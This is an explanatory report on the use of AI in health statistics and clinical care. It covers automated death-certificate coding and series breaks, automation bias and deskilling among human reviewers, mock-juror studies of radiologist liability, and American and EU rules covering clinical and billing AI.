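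In the French data for 2018 and 2019, some errors cancelled out and others skewed the totals. The system often misidentified deaths from skin disease, but the mistakes offset each other and the total was about right. It undercounted accidental poisoning by 8%, blood diseases by 7% and a small group called "other external causes" by 37%. By 2023 the gap for that last group had shrunk to 6.3%. The system overcounted dementia by about 2% in both periods, which could easily involve more deaths than the larger percentage errors because dementia is so much more common.

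A change of coding method can create a false trend in a statistic, while a steady bias mostly affects its level. CépiDc coded the deaths of 2020 in the traditional way, before it used the model on those of 2018 and 2019. If accidental poisonings really fell from 1,000 in 2019 to 950 in 2020, an 8% undercount in 2019 would make them appear to rise from 920 to 950. Zambetta and colleagues warn that the real fall in the poisoning rate was probably a little steeper than the published one, and they give similar cautions about other causes. CépiDc also records the method used to code each certificate in its database for researchers, who can use it to check whether a trend depends on the model.

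### New diseases

Like the models in the Kaohsiung trial, those at BLS and CépiDc can assign only the codes in their training data, so they give a case of a new disease an old code, possibly with high confidence. The model used for France's provisional 2018 and 2019 figures could not predict COVID-19. This did no harm for those years, but it would have made the model useless for coding deaths in 2020.

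BLS avoided the problem by having people code every 2020 case that mentioned "covid" or "corona". The automated share across all six codes fell from 85% to about 66%. After BLS added these cases to the training data, the share rose to 92%.

That solution worked because people already knew about the disease and what to search for. If a new lung disease kills 300 people before anyone has named it, the model will probably code the deaths as pneumonia or something similar. Human coders would be limited to the same codes, but one might notice the same strange description on several certificates and ask about it.

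### Revised codes and breaks in a series

A revised classification makes part of the training data obsolete. When BLS adopted new injury codes for 2023, it converted its old cases with a crosswalk, a table that links each old code to a new one. This fails when one old code splits into two, because the old record does not show which of them applies. The automated share for the five injury codes fell from an average of 94% to 80%. The share for occupation codes, which were not revised, rose from 83% to 89%, so the new injury codes very likely caused the drop. The threshold worked as intended by sending more of the uncertain cases to people, whereas an overconfident model would have kept coding them.

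Even perfect coding under a new classification can interrupt a statistical series, because the categories themselves have changed. Offices measure the break by coding the same deaths under both versions. National Vital Statistics Reports (2001) describes how American statisticians have done this since at least the fifth revision of the ICD. The result for each cause is

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the new version / deaths assigned to it under the old version

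Suppose 1,000 deaths in one year count as pneumonia under the old version and only 700 do under the new one, a ratio of 0.70. If the office records 714 pneumonia deaths the next year under the new version, the series appears to fall by 29%. Multiplying the old figure by 0.70 gives 700, so pneumonia deaths rose by 2%.

Statistics Canada's *Comparability of ICD-10 and ICD-9 for Mortality Statistics in Canada*, which used deaths from 1999, notes that the ratio measures a net effect. A value of 1.00 can mean that no deaths moved, or that 200 left the category and 200 others entered it.

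An office can use the same calculation when it replaces coders with a model. France's 37% undercount of other external causes corresponds to a ratio of 0.63. If the codes and the method change in the same year, the office has to measure the two effects separately:

total ratio = (people, new codes / people, old codes) × (model, new codes / people, new codes)

With values of 0.70 and 0.95, the total is 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. Someone who compared only the model's new figures with the old ones would not see that the software accounts for part of the fall. But double-coding is expensive for rare causes, because a sample of 10,000 deaths contains only about ten from a cause that accounts for one death in 1,000, which is far too few for a reliable ratio.

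The next large break will come with ICD-11. Anderson (2023), in *Implementation of ICD 11 for Mortality Reporting in the US*, says that the previous change took seven years and that revising the coding software and its decision tables took most of the time and money. His list of tasks for ICD-11 includes revising them again and doing a new comparability study.

Experts can write a rule for a new code before anyone has used it, but a model needs examples. CépiDc's model learned from nearly 5.9 million certificates, all coded under ICD-10, and in 2023 Zambetta and colleagues called the move to ICD-11 an open question. People would still have to code examples under a new classification, but Measure expected a neural network to need fewer of them because much of what it had learned about language would carry over.

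## Human review, liability and the law

Hospitals and developers commonly guard against machine errors by keeping a "human in the loop", a person who checks the output and can overrule it. The coders in the Kaohsiung trial, the doctors who receive sepsis alerts and the staff who review injury codes at BLS all have this role. But in experiments, reviewers accepted many wrong suggestions, and doctors may be reluctant to overrule software, even with good reason, because they could be sued for malpractice. Most of the American and European rules written for medical AI do not cover billing software and payment formulas.

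### When a review improves accuracy

A reviewer corrects some wrong suggestions but also spoils some right ones. Review improves accuracy only when

share of suggestions that are wrong × share of those corrected > share that are right × share of those spoiled

Suppose software assigns 1,000 codes and 950 are right. A reviewer who corrects 30% of the wrong codes and mistakenly changes 1% of the right ones fixes 15 errors and introduces about 10, a small net gain. If the software improves to 990 right codes, the same reviewer fixes 3 errors and still introduces about 10, so review makes the results worse. A hospital can avoid this by sending reviewers only the records where errors are likely, but it then depends on the software to identify those records.

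*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was more accurate, which fits the arithmetic above.

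### Do reviewers catch wrong suggestions?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the grades themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
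|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time. The radiologists knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake, so they may have been less careful than at work. But nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, which should have made the radiologists suspicious. Errors that occur once in a hundred cases are probably harder to catch.

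A common proposal is to have the software show the basis for its predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction.

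The researchers then used models with a deliberate bias, such as one that always gave patients aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points. It still fell by 9.1 points when highlighting pointed to irrelevant parts of the image, which should have exposed the fault. The two drops were not significantly different. Explanations of this kind evidently do not make ordinary clinicians good at spotting a model's faults.

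Training in AI did not stop doctors from being misled by a chatbot's errors in a smaller trial. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on AI. Half received chatbot advice with errors planted in three of the cases, and they scored 73% on average. The other half, whose advice had no planted errors, averaged 85%.

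No comparable test has measured how often medical coders catch wrong suggestions from software. The randomised trials in Taiwan and Scandinavia compared coding with and without software, but did not include planted errors to count how many the coders removed. Without such a count, a hospital does not know how effective its human review is. It could get one cheaply by adding a few dozen known errors to each month's suggestions, then removing any the coders miss before it sends the bills.

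### Skill after routine AI use

Reviewers may also lose the skill their job requires. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors in the study were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

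After the AI system was introduced, the doctors used it in some examinations but not in others. The researchers compared only examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

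Lost skill is only one possible explanation, because the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. The centres also became much busier, performing 1,382 examinations in the later period, and tired doctors find fewer adenomas. Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, which is below their unaided rate before the centres introduced it. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so something else probably lowered the rate in the later months.

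Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may have paid less attention when the software was off, which would be easier to reverse but just as bad for the patient. The study is a reason to keep measuring how well doctors perform without the software. Coding departments have reason to test their coders in the same way, because a coder who has spent a year approving suggestions may be slower and less accurate when a revised classification or a system failure requires coding from scratch.

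### What mock jurors decided

A doctor who overrules software and turns out to be wrong may have to defend that decision in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments on this question that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and others published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Members of the public, acting as jurors, read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In one case a brain bleed left the patient with irreversible brain damage, and in the other a lung cancer patient died.

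The researchers randomly assigned 652 people to five versions of the first case and 682 to five versions of the second. Each person then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient or family:

| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
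| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its positive findings are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were clearly harsher on the radiologist when the AI had found the abnormality than when the case involved no AI. The AI's agreement with the radiologist made no significant difference unless jurors also learned how rarely the AI was wrong when it reported no abnormality.

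Telling jurors that half of the AI's positive findings were false removed the penalty in the brain bleed case. In the lung cancer case, the share siding with the family fell by only 5.6 points, which could easily be chance with about 135 people in each group. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that many people assume AI is always right until they learn its error rate.

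Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports a follow-up experiment in which 282 people read one of two versions of the brain bleed case. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% found a breach of duty. When the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, 53% did, about the same as for the radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result might also reduce the anchoring that Dratsch and colleagues found, but it takes up some of the time hospitals hope to save.

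The experiments collected individual answers to short written cases, but real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. The radiologist was wrong in every version of the case, so the experiments don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who harmed a patient by following a false alarm. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

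### The reviewer's bind

Suppose a radiologist sees nothing wrong on 1,000 scans that the AI has flagged, but 10 of them show a bleed. If the radiologist trusts their own reading, 10 patients go untreated. If all 10 sue and juries decide as in the experiment, the radiologist loses about seven cases, compared with about six if the hospital had no AI. If the radiologist instead orders a second scan for everyone, no patient can sue over a missed bleed, but 990 patients have a scan they did not need. Patients and insurers, not the radiologist, pay for those scans.

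A reviewer in this position has a strong reason to defer to the software, yet the hospital employs the reviewer to disagree when it is wrong. Bernstein worries that this will lead to more "defensive medicine", tests ordered mainly to protect the doctor. A second scan is sometimes the right decision, and 10 missed bleeds are a serious matter. But the legal risk encourages reviewers to defer however poor the AI's flags are.

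The error rate could help correct this. In the tests of Epic's second sepsis model, most patients with an alert did not have sepsis. A doctor who had reasonably dismissed one of those alerts would want a jury to hear how often such alerts were wrong. But that is possible only if someone has measured the rate at the doctor's own hospital and the doctor's lawyer can get it.

Patients do not sue coders for malpractice, but coders feel pressure to keep profitable codes. Deleting one lowers the hospital's revenue, while a coder who accepts it usually hears nothing more about it.

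### The doctors' call for a liability shield

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, published a framework to reallocate liability for clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) notes that it also opposes indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can oblige a customer to cover the vendor's losses.

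In November the association went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the association also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data. The association argues that when a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a product, that organisation or the vendor should be responsible for the harm.

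The argument is strongest when a doctor could not have found the error. An AI system might misjudge how urgent an emergency patient's case is before any doctor sees it, or recommend a treatment based on incomplete laboratory results. Blaming the doctor would do little to prevent the next mistake, since only the vendor or hospital can fix the system. However, Johns Hopkins researchers cited by Bettelheim found that people consistently held doctors more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators.

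The main objection to shielding doctors from liability is that it could leave an injured patient with nobody to sue. In an Alabama wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If the law also protected the doctor, the family would have to pursue the clinic, which may not have required anyone to use the tool. A shield therefore makes sense only if the same law stops vendors from disclaiming responsibility.

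Shielding doctors from liability might also weaken their incentive to check the software's output. A careful doctor who knows the patient will sometimes notice that the software is missing a fact. A speaker on an AMA panel said that doctors using AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and asked for mandatory disclosure by developers so that doctors can carry that responsibility (Medical Economics, *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*).

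The protection would depend heavily on the words "as intended", and the vendor writes the instructions that define intended use. If the instructions require the doctor to verify every recommendation, a doctor who follows a wrong one has not used the product as intended and would lose the protection. Vendors have a regulatory reason to write such instructions, because American device law exempts some software on the basis that a doctor can check it.

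### Which software the FDA regulates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information about the patient or from general sources such as guidelines.
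- It gives recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software.

AI that reads scans fails the first condition, so it is a device. A published formula with a few inputs can easily pass all four. A sepsis alert from a model with 66 features probably fails the last, because a nurse or doctor has to act quickly and can't check how the model produced the alert. FDA guidance from 2022 treated time-critical alerts as devices. A revision in January 2026 relaxed the agency's approach to some tools that give a single recommendation, but did not exempt time-critical ones.

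Enforcement has lagged behind this reading. The FDA authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024. By then, hundreds of hospitals had used Epic's sepsis score for years.

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a significant change to a device, which is awkward for models that drift and need refitting. Since the end of 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each update, and assesses the risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another review, but anything outside the plan still needs a new submission.

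For example, a plan might let a manufacturer refit a kidney injury model every year if it meets fixed targets on recent patients. The protection this gives depends on the targets. If the only target is for AUROC, a badly calibrated update could pass. Even a plan with a calibration target should require someone to find out why outcomes have changed.

The FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new regulatory framework. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor performance after release, because customers can rarely find faults in a "black box". AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and opposes monitoring requirements that aren't based on a product's risk.

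### The federal disclosure rule

A separate American rule required disclosure without approving or rejecting any model. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software with a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about the tool since January 2025, including who built and funded it, its intended patients, its training data, its performance in validation and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

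In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish these "model cards". According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the agency's reasons were that the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful and that White House policy was to deregulate AI. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule of October 26, 2026 removes only 14, and Landi (2026) describes it as significantly scaled back in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. It still drops the model card requirement (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

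ONC's rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) takes effect on December 27, 2026, 60 days after its publication on October 28. A few amendments take effect on January 1, 2027.

ONC has a point about usefulness, because a vendor's own figures can mislead. A card giving Epic's AUROC for its first sepsis model would not have shown hospitals the much lower AUROC that Michigan found. But it might have led a careful buyer to ask how Epic had defined sepsis. The developer also had to supply the information without being asked, whereas hospitals must now obtain it by contract. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, from a programme that insures nurses against malpractice claims, advises buyers to negotiate for monitoring data, indemnification, adequate developer insurance and the removal of disclaimers. A large hospital chain may get these terms, but a small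 rural hospital probably has to accept the standard contract.

Another federal rule, issued under the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination in health care (Section 1557), requires providers to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discriminatory harm from the decision tools they use in patient care. The AMA opposed this as a sweeping new liability for doctors. Providers have more difficulty meeting the requirement if the developer doesn't describe the training data.

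### European duties and start dates

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act also lists particular high-risk uses, including triaging emergency patients and pricing health insurance for individuals.

Under the Act, a high-risk system must automatically log events while it runs, and its provider and the hospital must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These conditions are sensible,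 but the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The six-month minimum is also short for an audit trail, since a patient may sue years later.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the listed uses and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, moves these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed leaving most requirements for medical devices to device law.

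A new EU directive on product liability applies sooner, to products sold from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective system without proving negligence. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume there was one. The directive covers injury and property damage, but not a purely financial loss such as an overpaid hospital bill.

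### Where billing software and payment formulas fall

| Rule | Sepsis or kidney risk score | Coding software | Payment formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device law | Yes, unless it meets the four conditions | No | No |
| Federal disclosure rule (ending) | Yes, if supplied with certified record software | Possibly, on the same condition | No |
| Section 1557 rule on decision tools | Yes, if it uses facts such as age or sex | No | No |
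| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Yes, if device law requires outside assessment | Generally no | Only if it prices individuals' insurance |
| EU product liability | Yes, for injuries | Not for financial loss | Not for financial loss |

The gaps in the American rows are deliberate. The Cures Act excludes administrative software from the definition of a device, including software for billing and for analyzing past claims to predict future use of care. The government's explanation of the Section 1557 rule also lists automated medical coding among the activities the rule does not cover. Billing software is subject to payment audits and false-claims law, which apply after a bill is sent and set no standard that the software must meet beforehand.

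Outsiders can challenge changes to the Medicare Advantage payment formula during the public comment period. LEAD has weaker safeguards because the CMS Innovation Center runs it as a test, and the law that created the centre bars courts from reviewing the "elements, parameters, scope, and duration" of its tests. An ACO that thinks its AI score is badly designed would therefore have little chance of challenging the design in court. A White House memorandum of April 2025 directs federal agencies to test and monitor AI that has significant effects, and to offer a way to appeal. The memorandum may well apply to LEAD's score, but agencies can grant themselves waivers.

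### One wrong code, from vendor to regulator

Suppose a 74-year-old man who has full Medicaid and belongs to a private Medicare plan is admitted to the hospital with pneumonia. Two years earlier, a doctor suspected heart failure, but a heart scan ruled it out. His medical history still lists the suspected heart failure, and the hospital's software suggests a code for chronic heart failure. The coder accepts the code, which raises the insurer's payment to the hospital by $4,000.

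The insurer then reports the diagnosis to Medicare. With the heart failure weight of 0.406, a base payment of $1,000 a month and the two adjustments for 2027, its own revenue for the following year rises by

$1,000 × 0.406 ÷ 1.079 × 0.941 × 12 ≈ $4,250

| Who | How they could detect the error | What they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Compare coders' corrections across all its customers | Nothing, unless its contract covers the hospital's losses |
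| Coder | Read the scan report | Nothing directly |
| Hospital | Have coders recode a random sample without seeing the suggestions | $4,000 if the insurer reclaims it |
| Insurer | Look for heart drugs and follow-up visits in its claims | $4,000 to the hospital, and the extra revenue if Medicare reclaims it |
| CMS | Ask for the medical record in an audit | About $4,250, unless it recovers the money |

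The coder has the best chance of catching the error but the least time to look for it. The vendor could detect a pattern that no single hospital would notice, but only if hospitals send back their corrections. The insurer has the data and usually has a reason to challenge hospital bills, but rejecting this code would save it $4,000 and cost it $4,250. The public pays for the error until an audit happens to select this man's record.

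The code can also affect his treatment. If he later develops sepsis, a doctor who sees heart failure in his record may hesitate to give him the fluids he needs, because they can be dangerous for a failing heart. He could find the mistake by reading his records online, though few patients would recognise it.

A wrong risk score leaves fewer traces. If a sepsis model gives a dying patient a low score, no alert appears, so no one has anything to review. The hospital could find such cases by listing every sepsis death that had no alert. The vendor would not learn of them unless the hospital shared its outcomes, and the family may never know that a score existed. If the family sues, the defendants will most likely be the doctor and the hospital, whose malpractice insurers would pay. The hospital could then try to recover the money from the vendor under their contract. If software regulated as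 a device may have caused a death, the hospital must report the death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. It has no such duty for software outside device law.
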